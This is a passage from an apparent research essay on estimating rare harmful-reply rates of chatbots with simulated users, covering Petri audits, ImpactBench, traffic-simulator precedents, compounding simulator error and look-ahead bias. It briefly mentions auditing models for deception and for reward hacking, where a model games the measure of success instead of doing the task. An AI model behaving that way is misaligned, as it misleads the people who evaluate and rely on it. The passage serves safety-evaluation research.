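An evaluator who knows that crisis users matter could find this error with fairly little data, even though the real sample would probably contain no harmful conversations. Ten thousand real conversations would contain about ten crisis users, while ten thousand simulated ones would contain about one. The error is harder to find when it involves a group of users that nobody has thought to count.

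### Tests that create risky users on purpose

Many safety tests make up for the shortage of risky users by simulating them. Petri, an open-source tool Anthropic released in October 2025, uses an "auditor" model to set up scenarios and play the users and tools in multi-turn conversations. A judge model then scores the transcripts for behaviour such as deception or cooperation with harmful requests. Anthropic has used Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it used similar auditing agents for the Claude 4 system card.

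These tests estimate how often a model fails in a given scenario. As with personas, an evaluator needs weights to turn the results into a frequency. If $w_z$ is the share of real conversations that match scenario $z$, and $p_z$ is the failure rate within it, then

$$p = \sum_z w_z\,p_z + w_{\text{other}}\,p_{\text{other}}$$

The last term covers everything that the test's designers left out. Petri and similar tests measure the $p_z$ but provide no weights. For example, in OpenAI's test of GPT-5.5 with hostile simulated users, 6.3% of replies about self-harm were unsafe. Replies to such users would add 63 unsafe replies per million if they made up one in 1,000 of all replies, but 0.6 if they made up one in 100,000. The weight has to match the behaviour in the test as well as the topic, because most people who mention self-harm are not trying to get round a refusal.

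ImpactBench shows how much the choice of scenarios can affect an average. It tested ten models in 48,540 conversations. When a scenario tested for a harmful behaviour, the models avoided that behaviour 53.1% of the time. The figure was 72.8% for privacy and security but only 16.3% for learning, where a typical failure is to do a student's work instead of teaching. With a larger share of privacy scenarios, the same models would have had a higher average. The main scores weight every conversation equally, and a second analysis weights each of the 26 sources of test criteria equally, but neither reflects how often people meet these situations.

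ImpactBench also reduces the natural variety of users, which helps when comparing models. Each scenario has "anchors" that tell the simulated user to do something specific at a chosen turn, such as mention an approaching deadline. In a check on 48 scenarios, the objectives covered differed between repeated conversations 6.1% of the time with anchors and 18.9% without them. The anchors ensure that every model faces the same difficult moment, but real users reach that moment only sometimes, and the harmful-output rate depends partly on how often they do.

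Making a test more realistic does not supply the missing weights. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave Petri's auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases for audits of reward hacking, in which a model games the measure of success instead of doing the task. Their realism score, which measures how hard it is to distinguish the transcripts from real use, rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, but the rate of reward hacking did not change significantly. Perhaps the old scenarios were already realistic in the ways that affect reward hacking, or perhaps the choice of tasks mattered more than their realism. In either case, the large improvement in realism is weak evidence of how close the measured rate is to the rate in real use.

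In principle, an evaluator could weight individual messages instead of whole scenarios. A hostile simulator, $q$, would write the user's side, and a simulator trained on logs would supply the weight of each conversation:

$$W = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{P_{\text{sim}}(u_t \mid h_{t-1})}{q(u_t \mid h_{t-1})}$$

This is importance sampling again, applied to the user's messages instead of the chatbot's replies. If the trained simulator makes crisis users ten times too rare, the weights will too.

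### Why Petri and WildChat rank models alike

One result seems to suggest that the choice of users hardly matters. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four companies answer 10,000 prompts from WildChat, and GPT-5.4 Thinking judged whether each reply contained anything misaligned. Eleven of these models also had published Petri scores. The two methods put 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order (Spearman correlation 0.973), although the WildChat prompts come from ordinary conversations that are two to three years old and Petri uses invented, high-stakes scenarios.

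Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations but don't know which is right. Ordinary conversations may reveal a general tendency that also determines how a model behaves when the stakes are high. Or Petri's overall score may depend largely on common failures, such as made-up facts or poor judgement about what to refuse, in which case both methods measure general quality.

The WildChat ranking must come mainly from common failures, because a behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 replies would probably not appear in a sample of 10,000. So Petri's overall score ranks models in much the same order as their rates of common failures. This fits the second explanation directly, but it fits the first only if common and rare failures rise and fall together. Both scores also followed a similar trend over time, so release dates may explain some of the agreement.

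Agreement was much weaker for individual kinds of failure. When Sheahan and Carroll ranked five OpenAI models separately in each of 18 categories, the rankings from WildChat had an average correlation of 0.57 with the rankings by real rates. An accurate overall ranking may therefore not show which of two models is worse on the particular harm an evaluator cares about.

### Can a safety-trained model play a dangerous user?

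Most prompted simulators are assistants that developers have trained to be helpful and harmless, so they might refuse to write an abusive message or might make a desperate person sound calm. In the crisis example, suppose the simulator produces the right number of crisis users but makes them so mild that the chatbot fails 0.2% of the time instead of 2%. The total again falls from 21 to 3 per million, just as if nine in ten crisis users were missing.

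There is little direct evidence on this. No published study appears to have compared simulated users who are in crisis or have harmful aims with a matched group of real ones. Some of the indirect evidence is discouraging. For example, when Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5 mini to show frustration, it displayed emotion less often.

ImpactBench gives some contrary evidence. Ten of its own experts reviewed 86 conversations in which Claude Sonnet 5 played the user. They rated the pressure on the chatbot as significant or extreme in 71% of the conversations and the user as somewhat or very realistic in 81%. A safety-trained model can evidently be persistent when told to. However, persistence is probably easier to imitate than distress, and the experts judged only whether the behaviour was plausible. In a smaller test, instructions to provoke a failure also had no clear effect. The share of failures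 was 35.9% without them and 39.8% with them (95% interval for the difference: −3.7 to 12.0 percentage points).

A simulator can also make distress too obvious. The conversations would look more alarming to a reader, but the simulated rate would also fall, because the chatbot would recognise the danger more easily.

### Simulated drivers and real crashes

The closest successful precedent comes from traffic research. Developers of self-driving cars need simulated human drivers who crash about as often as real ones, or a few times per million miles in the United States. Unlike most harmful conversations, crashes leave police records, which researchers can use to check the simulated rate.

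In *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism*, Yan, Zou and colleagues (2023) recorded traffic at a busy two-lane roundabout in Ann Arbor, Michigan. They trained a neural network to predict every vehicle's next movements from the previous two seconds. Their complete simulator closely matched real speeds, distances and yielding behaviour. But the network alone could produce more crashes than was realistic, because its training data contained very few dangerous moments.

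They fixed this with a correction. Whenever the network predicts a crash, the simulator lets it happen with a certain acceptance probability, $a$, and otherwise a second network steers the vehicles apart. To set $a$, the researchers ran the simulation, compared its crash rate with the real one, and adjusted:

$$a_{\text{new}} = a_{\text{old}} \times \frac{\text{real crash rate}}{\text{simulated crash rate}}$$

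They repeated this until the rates agreed, then adjusted $a$ separately for each type of crash. In about 15,000 hours of simulated traffic, the final rate was 1.25 crashes per 10,000 km, compared with a real rate of 1.21.

The researchers fitted the simulator to the real rate and the real mix of crash types, so its close match on those two measures does not show that it can predict them. The severity of the crashes and the pattern of near misses are better evidence, because the simulator came close to the real figures without being fitted to them.

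A correction of this kind can also fail when the model under test changes. In the crisis example, an evaluator who knew the old model's real rate could multiply every simulated rate by seven, which turns 3 into the correct 21. For the new model, the same correction turns 4 into 28, while the true rate is 13. The corrected rates therefore make the new model look less safe than the old one, when it is actually safer.

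Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior*, tried to reproduce the real crash rate without fitting their model to it. They argue that simulators get this rate wrong because they model the random part of driving with a bell curve, which fits ordinary behaviour but greatly underestimates how often extreme behaviour occurs. They trained a network to predict each vehicle's acceleration, then measured how often the real acceleration was more than five standard deviations from the prediction. On average across their datasets, this happened about 70,000 times as often as the bell curve implied.

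They replaced the bell curve with a distribution whose tail shrinks much more slowly. If $\delta$ is the probability that the error exceeds $\sigma$ standard deviations in either direction, their formula is

$$\delta = \left(1 + \frac{\sigma}{a}\right)^{1/k}$$

where $a$ sets the scale and the negative number $k$ sets how slowly the tail shrinks. Here $a$ has nothing to do with the acceptance probability. Both numbers come from ordinary driving data, without crash records.

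With the bell curve, simulated human drivers covered 35.3 million miles without a crash. At the real rate of about 2 crashes per million miles, they would have had around 70. With the new distribution, they had 3.1 crashes per million miles, which was not significantly different from the real rate. This is the best evidence in either field that a simulator can predict a rare rate it was not fitted to. But judging by the significance test that Chen and colleagues report, the 3.1 figure is based on only about four simulated crashes, so the simulator's true crash rate could be several times the real one.

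The driving studies also show that an evaluator can't assume which way a simulator errs. Chen and colleagues' bell-curve simulation produced no crashes, while Yan and colleagues' network, which also used a bell curve, tended to produce too many.

Later work has returned to fitting. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, acknowledge that a simulation may have realistic driving but still get the rate of dangerous events wrong. They give simulated drivers human errors, such as briefly failing to notice a nearby vehicle, and adjust the probability of each error until the frequency of each crash type matches real statistics. In Part II (2026), the simulated rate was 2.93 crashes per million miles and the real rate was 3.00.

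They then test self-driving software in a more dangerous version of this traffic. At each risky moment, the simulator picks the nearby vehicle most likely to cause a crash and makes it behave dangerously more often than a real driver would. Importance-sampling weights then convert the results into a crash rate for normal traffic. Petri has no comparable model of normal user traffic. *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* reports an earlier test of the same kind, in which this approach was just as accurate as running the normal simulation and several orders of magnitude faster. That test compared two simulations, so it can't show whether either matches real roads.

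Liu, Wang and colleagues estimated that Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, would crash about 3,000 times per million miles, or 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. A simulator doesn't have to be very accurate to show that the system crashes more often than a person, because even if it overstated the crash rate tenfold, the system would still crash about 100 times as often. Most comparisons between a new chatbot and its predecessor are much closer.

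Researchers can also reproduce the mix of crash types without knowing how often crashes happen. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) describes a generator that matched the mix of crash types in real records more closely than the comparison methods did. A similar tool for chatbots could produce a realistic collection of harmful conversations without showing whether one conversation in a thousand or one in a million is harmful.

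### No equivalent check for chatbots

No published study appears to have compared a learned user simulator's estimate of a rare harm with the rate among real users. The customer-service studies compared failure rates of about a third or more. ImpactBench's developers checked the quality of the scenarios, the realism of the simulated users and the reliability of the judge. OpenAI's comparison with real rates used no simulated users.

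Such a study would be harder than the driving one. Crashes are physical events, so observers would usually agree on how many there were, while the number of harmful replies depends on the grader. The conversations are also private, so an outside researcher can look up how many crashes happened at a roundabout in Michigan, but not how many ChatGPT users in crisis received a harmful reply. OpenAI could run the comparison, since it has already used its own logs and graders to check deployment simulation.

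## How does simulator error grow over a conversation?

A simulator reads its own earlier messages before writing the next one, so an early mistake can affect the rest of the conversation. The overall difference between real and simulated conversations grows at most in proportion to their length. But if a harm requires the user to do the same unlikely thing many times in a row, the simulated rate of that harm can be wrong by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of repetitions. We assume for now that the chatbot is the one whose logs trained the simulator, since a new chatbot would introduce further errors.

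### From one message to a whole conversation

Suppose that after any conversation so far, the simulator's probabilities for the next message are within a total variation distance $e$ of real users' probabilities. Now imagine a real and a simulated conversation running side by side. While the two are identical, we can link their random draws so that both users write the same next message with probability at least $1-e$. The chatbot's replies can then match too, because the same policy is answering the same history. After $T$ user messages, the conversations are still identical with probability at least $(1-e)^T$, which limits the distance between whole conversations:

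$$\text{distance after } T \text{ turns} \;\le\; 1-(1-e)^T \;\le\; Te$$

If $e$ is 0.02, the limit after ten turns is 0.18, or 0.2 by the simpler formula. After 50 turns it is 0.64, while the simpler formula gives 1, which is uninformative because no distance can exceed 1.

This is a form of the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002 to study how a learning system should explore an unfamiliar environment. Lobel and Parr (2024) give the tighter version in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*. They point out that the usual proof adds an error of $e$ at every step, even after the errors add up to more than the total probability.

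Lobel and Parr also use a two-state example to show that their bound can't be improved. The real system always stays in one state, while the model has a small chance at each step of moving permanently to the other. For a chatbot, the equivalent would be real users who never stop talking about some plan and simulated users who drop it for good with probability $e$ at each turn. After $T$ turns, only a share $(1-e)^T$ of simulated users are still on the subject. The distance is exactly as large as the bound allows because every error goes in the same direction and nothing later reverses it.

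The simulator doesn't have to be accurate after every imaginable conversation. A version of the lemma in *Off-policy evaluation for MDPs with unknown structure* (2015) requires accuracy only for the policy under test. It is also enough for the error to be small on average. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) averages over the situations that arise in the simulation, but for a chatbot that average would be hard to measure, because nobody knows how a real user would have continued a simulated conversation. An average over real conversations is more practical, since the logs contain what the user wrote next.

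### Adding up harmful replies

The limit of $Te$ applies to the share of conversations with at least one harmful reply. An evaluator may instead want the average number of harmful replies per conversation. The reply at turn $t$ follows $t$ user messages, so its probability of being harmful can be wrong by at most $te$. Adding this up over all turns gives

$$e\,(1+2+\cdots+T) = \frac{e\,T(T+1)}{2}$$

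which grows with the square of $T$. With an $e$ of 0.02, the limit is 1.1 harmful replies for a ten-turn conversation and 4.2 for a twenty-turn one. The square appears only because longer conversations also have more replies to count. Dividing by $T$ gives the limit for the rate per reply, $e(T+1)/2$, which grows linearly.

Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, prove a version for dialogue. They write $\delta_i$ for the simulator's average error at turn $i$, measured over real conversations of $H$ turns, and $J$ for the expected total reward of a conversation:

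$$|J_{\text{real}} - J_{\text{sim}}| \le R_{\max}\sum_{i=0}^{H-1}(H-i)\,\delta_i$$

Here $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward at one turn. An evaluator can count harmful replies by setting the reward to 1 for each harmful reply and 0 for the rest. The errors $\delta_i$ are measured as twice the total variation distance, so the numbers differ from those above by a constant factor. In a seven-turn conversation, an error in the first user message counts seven times and an error in the last counts once, because the first error affects every later turn.

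Wang and colleagues prove that simulator errors grow at most quadratically over a conversation. The real growth could be much slower, so the theorem does not establish their conclusion that the errors compound quadratically.

Their experiments use simulated users to train a chatbot rather than to test one. The chatbot, the small open model Gemma-3-4B, either tutored a student through a hard maths problem or edited a document with a user, in conversations of up to seven rounds. The editing score measures how closely the final document matches a target text.

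| How the chatbot was trained | Maths accuracy | Editing score |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 82.3% | 32.2 |
| On fixed conversation logs | 85.0% | 33.8 |
| With a prompted simulator | 89.3% | 26.1 |
| With a fine-tuned simulator | 91.5% | 34.6 |

Training with the prompted simulator improved the chatbot's maths but left it worse at editing than it had been without further training. This suggests that a poor simulator can make a chatbot worse, but the study involved no people. A larger language model, Qwen3-235B, wrote the "human" messages used to train the fine-tuned simulator and also simulated the user in the final test. The fine-tuned simulator therefore had an advantage, because it had learned to imitate the test user.

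The experiments also don't test how fast errors grow, because Wang and colleagues report final scores, not errors by turn. They gave the chatbot its reward only at the end of each conversation, and in that setting their argument gives a bound that grows linearly.

### Why these bounds don't help with rare harms

To guarantee that a simulator reproduces a rate of one in 10,000 to within a factor of two, the distance between the distributions of whole simulated and real conversations must be at most 0.00005, or about 0.000005 per message over ten turns. If the error per message is 0.02, the bound allows any simulated rate from zero to about 18%.

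Current simulators are far less accurate than this. Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) introduced UserLM-2.0, the successor to UserLM-8b, in *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*. They first trained it on logs, then rewarded it for covering the user's task and for fooling a discriminator. They retrained the discriminator every 25 steps so that the simulator couldn't keep exploiting the same weaknesses. They then tested UserLM-2.0 with a separate discriminator trained to recognise its conversations. This discriminator gave the simulated conversations an average 9% chance of being real. Real conversations received an average of 96% across the discriminators for all the simulators tested.

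The average of a score between 0 and 1 can't differ between two distributions by more than their total variation distance. The distance between UserLM-2.0's conversations and real ones is therefore probably close to 0.87 or more. Part of that distance may come from the use of different chatbots, since the real users talked to ChatGPT and the simulated ones to Qwen3.5-9B, but it is still thousands of times too large for a useful guarantee.

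The simulated harm rate could still be right, since the discriminator may rely on message length or punctuation, which might have no effect on whether the chatbot produces harmful output.

### Errors that multiply

Suppose a chatbot gives a harmful answer only to users who keep asking through eight refusals. After each refusal, a real user asks again with probability 0.6 and a simulated user with probability 0.5.

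| Refusals in a row | Real users still asking | Simulated users still asking | Too rare by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 36% | 25% | 1.4x |
| 4 | 13% | 6.3% | 2.1x |
| 8 | 1.7% | 0.39% | 4.3x |
| 16 | 0.028% | 0.0015% | 18x |

If the chatbot then gives a harmful answer to one in 100 of the users who get through eight refusals, the true rate is 1.7 per 10,000 conversations and the simulated rate is 0.4. The simulator is off by a factor of only 1.2 at each step, but over eight steps the error compounds to a factor of 4.3.

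In percentage points, the gap shrinks from 11 after two refusals to 0.03 after sixteen, even as the ratio gets worse.

In general, if a harm takes $k$ steps, with probability $q$ at each step for real users and $q_{\text{sim}}$ for simulated ones, the simulated path is too common or too rare by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{q_{\text{sim}}}{q}\right)^{k}$$

The simulator has to get each probability right to within about 9% to stay within a factor of two over eight steps, and to within about 4% over sixteen steps.

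Errors in opposite directions cancel, so a simulator that is 1.2x too low at four steps and 1.2x too high at the other four gets the final probability right. Biases that go the same way at every turn are more dangerous because they compound, and simulated users have such biases. In *PRISM-X* (2026), which compared real and simulated users' conversations, simulated users routinely agreed with the assistant and praised its answers. They averaged 3.41 on a ten-point scale of sycophancy, while real users averaged 1.18 and 90% of them received the lowest possible score. Simulated users this agreeable are unlikely to keep arguing through eight refusals.

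Logs also contain less data about each later step. Of 1,000 real users who receive a first refusal, only about 28 reach the eighth. If 17 of those 28 ask again, the 95% confidence interval for the probability of asking again runs from roughly 40% to just under 80%.

### Keeping one set of beliefs for the whole rollout

An uncertain probability can give very different results depending on how the evaluator carries it through a rollout. Suppose the logs leave two possibilities for how often users ask again after a refusal, 0.4 and 0.8, and both are equally likely. The evaluator could pick one value at the start of each rollout and keep it for all eight refusals, or pick again at every refusal:

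$$\text{keep one value: } \frac{0.4^8+0.8^8}{2}\approx 0.084 \qquad\qquad \text{redraw each turn: } \left(\frac{0.4+0.8}{2}\right)^8\approx 0.017$$

Redrawing the probability at each turn makes the estimate five times smaller. The evaluator doesn't know the true probability, but it stays the same throughout a conversation. Redrawing lets a high value at one turn offset a low value at the next, so the simulation behaves as though the evaluator knew that the probability was 0.6.

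If the probability that a user continues after each refusal is 0.8, about 17% of users get through eight refusals. If it is 0.4, only 0.07% do. The average of these rates is 8.4%, but that can't be the true rate, which is one or the other. Because the two rates differ by a factor of 256, an evaluator should report both instead of only their average.

The same arithmetic means something different if half of the users in the logs ask again with probability 0.4 and half with probability 0.8. The variation is then a real difference between users, and 8.4% is the actual share who ask again after each of eight refusals. The simulator has to keep each user's type fixed during a conversation, which it can do without an explicit label if it infers the type from the conversation so far. Someone who has asked again four times has a 94% chance of being the more persistent type, so the probability of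 asking again should rise from 0.6 at the first refusal to 0.78 at the fifth. A simulator that stays at 0.6 would be correct at the first refusal but would make the eight-refusal path five times too rare.

Robotics researchers have met the same problem with learned models of how a machine moves. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, Chua and colleagues (2018) use an ensemble, a set of models each trained on a different random resample of the same data. The models' predictions tend to be similar where data are plentiful but may differ where data are thin. Their TS1 method redraws a model from the ensemble at every step, while TS∞ keeps the same model for the whole rollout. They note that keeping the same model makes it possible to separate uncertainty about the system from the system's own randomness.

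An evaluator could do the same with users by training ten simulators on resampled logs and running complete conversations with each. Differences between the ten estimated rates beyond sampling error would reflect model uncertainty, which pooling the rollouts into one rate would hide. The method takes a lot of compute because each simulator needs enough rollouts for its own estimate. If one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, getting a standard error of 10% of that rate takes a million rollouts per simulator, or ten million in all.

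Ensembles can still be overconfident. If no user in the logs told a particular cover story, no resample will contain it. All ten simulators may then assign the story a probability near zero, even though none of them had any data about it.

### When errors stop growing

Errors don't have to accumulate if later turns correct earlier ones. Suppose each turn removes half of the existing difference between the real and simulated conversations and then adds a new error of 0.02. The difference approaches 0.04 and stays there, however long the conversation lasts. If each turn keeps a share $c$ of the old difference and adds $e$, the limit is

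$$e + ce + c^2e + \cdots = \frac{e}{1-c} \qquad \text{for } c<1$$

*On Training in Imagination* (2026) contains a bound of this kind for systems without randomness. The bound stays finite if small differences between two states don't grow too fast from one step to the next. Conversations are random, so the proof doesn't carry over directly, but errors can also stay limited in a conversation. A simulated user may misread an answer at turn three, and the chatbot may clear up the misunderstanding at turn four. A user who changes the subject can also make the earlier turns mostly irrelevant.

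*Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (2019) tested whether a language model's text gets steadily worse because the model has to continue its own imperfect output. The text lost some quality, but the loss did not grow with the length of the preceding text, and the models could often recover from distorted beginnings. Those models were far weaker than current ones, and the tests covered ordinary text rather than conversations.

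*Drift No More?* (2025) addresses the problem more directly by comparing a model with a more reliable reference model at each turn, using Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of the difference between two distributions. The divergence tended to level off instead of growing without limit. But both models read the same conversation history before each comparison, so the measurement captures the new error at each turn and leaves out the differences already built up in the history. The bound of $Te$ already assumes a constant error per turn. In the example with eight refusals, the simulator's error is the same at every turn, and the final estimate is still wrong by a factor of 4.3.

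Some errors also can't be corrected later in the conversation. If a simulated user gives up at turn three when a real one would have continued, the conversation ends there. And once a conversation contains a harmful reply, it counts as harmful whatever happens afterwards.

### Drift measured turn by turn

There is little direct evidence on how simulated users change during a conversation. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) observes that most research treats a model's output as the result of a single trial and does not test whether the simulated behaviour gets worse over a long interaction.

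*LLM-Based Educational Simulation* (2026) looked for drift by having language models play students with different levels of ADHD symptoms. Observers saw the symptoms of the high- and moderate-intensity personas fade in unscripted conversations, but very little in scripted ones. The models' own descriptions of their personas stayed stable in both cases, so asking a simulator whether it is still in character is a poor check for drift. If simulated users in crisis calm down in the same way, the simulation will most often miss harms that take a long conversation to develop.

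Gul and colleagues tracked how much of the task users had revealed after each turn, in conversations of at most six turns. Real users had revealed 56% after their first message, while two prompted assistant models playing the user had revealed 70% to 77%. Simulators trained only on logs didn't reveal the task too early, but they often never revealed all of it. By the end, UserLM-8b had revealed 68% of the task, compared with 90% for UserLM-2.0. An average error can therefore start large and shrink, as with the prompted models, or grow during the conversation.

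They also grouped tasks by how many separate pieces of information the user had to convey. More pieces usually mean a longer conversation. A conversation passed their naturalness test if at least one of three discriminators rated it as probably real.

| Pieces of information in the task | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UserLM-8b, judged natural | 76% | 59% | 39% | 29% |
| UserLM-2.0, judged natural | 95% | 79% | 64% | 53% |
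| UserLM-2.0, judged natural and faithful to the task | 91% | 50% | 37% | 13% |
| Real users, judged natural and faithful to the task | 88% | 76% | 82% | 82% |

The decline for simulated users is consistent with errors adding up, but it doesn't show that later messages are less realistic than earlier ones. A longer conversation also gives a discriminator more text, so ten equally unrealistic messages would be easier to recognise as simulated than two.

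*TRACER* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest case of simulated users whose text differs only slightly from that of real users but whose outcomes differ greatly. It used real conversations in which businesses' automated agents tried to get customers to leave their contact details. In the test set, 51% of real users did so. The simulated users talked to the same agent that the business had deployed, so a change in the agent's policy can't explain the difference in results.

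A simulator trained only to imitate users' messages left contact details in 12% of conversations, which is too low by a factor of 4.2. Further training on whole conversations rewarded the simulator for matching the real user's final decision and the changes in the user's interest. This raised the rate to 50%, but the average distance between simulated and real messages changed much less, from 0.380 to 0.357. For prompted general-purpose models, the distance was 0.47 to 0.51.

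Chen, Pan and colleagues don't break down the first simulator's error by turn, so we can't tell whether it built up gradually or came from one wrong decision near the end. The corrected simulator was less accurate for smaller groups. Within groups of similar customers of the same business, its rates differed from the real ones by an average of about 17 percentage points. Some of that difference is due to chance, because the groups averaged only about five real conversations each.

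Training on outcomes worked here because about half of the users left their details. A harm that occurs once in 10,000 conversations would appear, on average, less than once in the 8,040 training conversations.

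## What goes wrong when the simulator meets a new model?

Evaluators want a simulator for models that have no logs yet, so the simulator always talks to a different chatbot from the one in its training data. This can distort the estimated harmful-output rate in three ways. The new model may lead conversations into situations that are rare in the logs. The labels that steer the simulator may reflect the old model's behaviour. And real users may ask for different things once a model can do more.

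### Conversations that are rare in the logs

Suppose 1,000 logged users asked the same medical question, and the old model refused 990 of them. The logs then contain 990 reactions to a refusal and ten to an answer. If the new model answers 900 of every 1,000 simulated users who ask this question, those 900 conversations will depend on what the simulator learned from ten people.

Testing the simulator on old logs would hardly reveal the problem. Suppose the total variation distance between simulated and real next messages is 0.01 after a refusal and 0.5 after an answer. The average error is then about 0.015 on the old logs but 0.45 with the new model, thirty times as large, even though the simulator hasn't changed.

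Small differences between two models can add up over a conversation, as simulator errors do. Wang and colleagues prove that the distance between two models' conversation histories is at most the sum of the average distances between their replies so far. But two language models almost never write the same long reply word for word, so the distance between their exact replies is close to 1, which makes the bound useless after one turn. The bound is useful only if the evaluator groups replies by what matters to the user, such as whether the model refused. It is also a worst case, and old prefixes had only a small measured effect on OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5.4.

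Wang and colleagues explain why a maths tutor chatbot trained on logs from expert tutors would not learn to recover from its own mistakes. If the chatbot makes a small mistake at the first turn, a real student would object or get confused, but the logs contain no such moments. A simulated student trained on the same logs has a matching gap, because the logs contain no examples of a student correcting a tutor.

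### Labels written after the conversation

Developers often steer a simulator with a label such as "easily frustrated". They commonly make these labels by having another model read each finished conversation and describe the user. The simulator then learns to predict every user message from the label and the conversation so far.

Tennenholtz and colleagues show that such labels build the old chatbot's behaviour into the simulated users. If a support bot gave unhelpful answers, many of its users became angry, and the labelling model may have labelled them easily frustrated. Simulated users with that label will get angry at a new chatbot even if its answers are perfect. They call this look-ahead bias, because the label gives the simulator information at the first turn about what happened later.

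Its main example is a shopping agent that recommends one of two items. Shoppers buy item 1 in 80% of the cases where it is recommended, and item 0 in 20%. The old agent recommended each item equally often, so half of the logged conversations ended in a purchase. The simulator's label is whether the shopper bought something. To simulate ordinary traffic, the evaluator gives half of the simulated shoppers the label "buys", and they buy whatever the agent recommends. A new agent that always recommends item 1 would therefore have a success rate of 50% in simulation, although it would succeed 80% of the time with real shoppers.

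Even with the old agent, the simulator gets only the total right. In the simulation, each item sells half of the time, but one actually sells four times as often as the other.

The general result gives the ratio between the simulated and true probabilities of a conversation $\tau$. Let $b_t$ be the probability of the conversation's label in the old logs just before the chatbot's reply at turn $t$, and let $c_t$ be its probability just after. If each conversation can get only one label, then

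$$\frac{P_{\text{sim}}(\tau)}{P(\tau)} = \frac{b_1}{c_1} \times \frac{b_2}{c_2} \times \cdots \times \frac{b_T}{c_T}$$

A reply that doesn't affect the label's probability has a factor of 1 and adds no bias. If the shopper buys item 1, the factor is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, which reduces the true 80% to 50%. If the shopper leaves after seeing item 1, the factor is 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, which raises the true 20% to 50%.

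The same bias could hide a harm. Suppose 10% of distressed users became more distressed while talking to the old model, and 40% would with the new one. If the new model gives harmful replies only to people whose distress has grown, a simulator that takes its labels from the old logs will underestimate the harmful-output rate by a factor of four.

The task summaries behind UserLM-8b and the user profiles in SimulatorArena both came from finished conversations, so they could have this bias too. The bias is larger when a label reveals more about the old chatbot's replies. For example, "rejected the first two drafts" reveals much more about them than "wants a birthday poem" does.

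An evaluator can avoid the bias by using no labels. Tennenholtz and colleagues mention this option in a footnote but add that it defeats the purpose of controllable testing. That objection applies to testing a particular kind of user. An unlabelled simulator is still a reasonable choice for estimating an overall harmful-output rate, which requires users in their natural proportions.

### How the mismatch grows

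The paper's second theorem concerns a labelled simulator that talks to a new model. Let $\rho_t$ be the true probability of the user's message at turn $t$, given the label and the new model, divided by the simulated probability. Multiplying these ratios over a conversation gives $\rho_{1:T}$, which would always be 1 for a perfect simulator. If the variance of $\rho_t$ is at least $\eta$ at every turn, whatever the conversation so far, then

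$$\operatorname{Var}(\rho_{1:T}) \ge (1+\eta)^T - 1$$

In the paper's example, users open with request A or request B equally often. With the old model, A always succeeds and B succeeds half the time. With the new model, the success rates are 50% and 10%. A therefore opens 67% of successful conversations with the old model and 83% with the new one. A simulator told to produce a successful conversation will still open with A only 67% of the time. The variance of $\rho_1$ is 0.125. If the variance were this high at every turn, the variance of the product would be at least 0.8 after five turns and 2.2 after ten.

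The argument here depends heavily on the condition on $\eta$. Tennenholtz and colleagues overstate their case when they claim that any new policy guarantees it. If the new model had halved both success rates, to 50% and 25%, A would still make up 67% of the successes and the simulator's opening messages would be right. A new model can also differ from the old one in ways unrelated to the label.

The theorem is also about the ratio $\rho_{1:T}$, not the harmful-output rate. An evaluator who counts harmful replies never uses this ratio, and the count has the usual sampling error. A large variance in the ratio means the simulator produces the wrong mix of conversations, so the estimated rate can have a narrow error bar and still be far off.

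### Three remedies

The paper's first remedy is to use only traits fixed before the conversation, such as the user's age or reason for coming. The chatbot cannot have influenced these traits, so each factor in the bias formula is exactly 1. Chat logs rarely record them, though, so the researchers approximated them with a "cognitive profile" that Gemini 3.1 Pro inferred from the finished conversation. The profile included the user's tone, with options such as "adversarial" and "urgent" that the old chatbot could have provoked. The experiment therefore tested only an approximation of the remedy.

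Another remedy is to update the user's state at every turn. Before each message, the simulator writes a short note on the user's emotion, mental load and intention, using only the conversation so far. The model that labels the training data is also given only the earlier part of the conversation, so its mistakes cannot leak information about later turns.

This takes away some control, because the evaluator can no longer demand a user who ends up frustrated. To get some of it back, the researchers added a profile, fixed at the start, that determines how quickly the user loses patience. They tried it with four shopping agents and ran 500 simulated conversations with each:

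| Share of users who became frustrated | Real shoppers | Told to end frustrated | Average patience | Low patience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain Expert (dry, technical) | 13.4% | 77.4% | 14.8% | 38.6% |
| Efficient Matchmaker (very terse) | 11.9% | 75.6% | 16.6% | 32.4% |
| Enthusiastic Rambler | 8.9% | 75.2% | 11.0% | 14.6% |
| Empathetic Listener | 8.1% | 78.0% | 9.8% | 9.8% |

Simulated users told to end frustrated did so about equally often with every agent, so they couldn't be used to compare agents. Results for the average-patience profile were within five percentage points of those for real shoppers with all four agents. The low-patience figures look plausible, but the researchers had no group of impatient shoppers to check them against.

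The last remedy is to tell the simulator about the chatbot it is talking to. The researchers trained the simulator on conversations with several chatbots, including each one's system prompt, and gave it the new chatbot's prompt at test time. If that prompt is secret, they suggest using a written summary of the chatbot's behaviour instead.

This works best when the prompt describes what has changed, but two versions of a general-purpose chatbot may have nearly the same system prompt and differ mainly in their training. A summary based on a few hundred replies would also miss a behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 replies.

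### A test with unfamiliar shopping agents

To test the remedies, Tennenholtz and colleagues collected conversations in which paid participants shopped for footwear with agents that had different system prompts. They trained simulators on nine agents and tested them on the four in the table above. The test agents were proxies, made by training a Gemini 2.5 model to imitate the originals.

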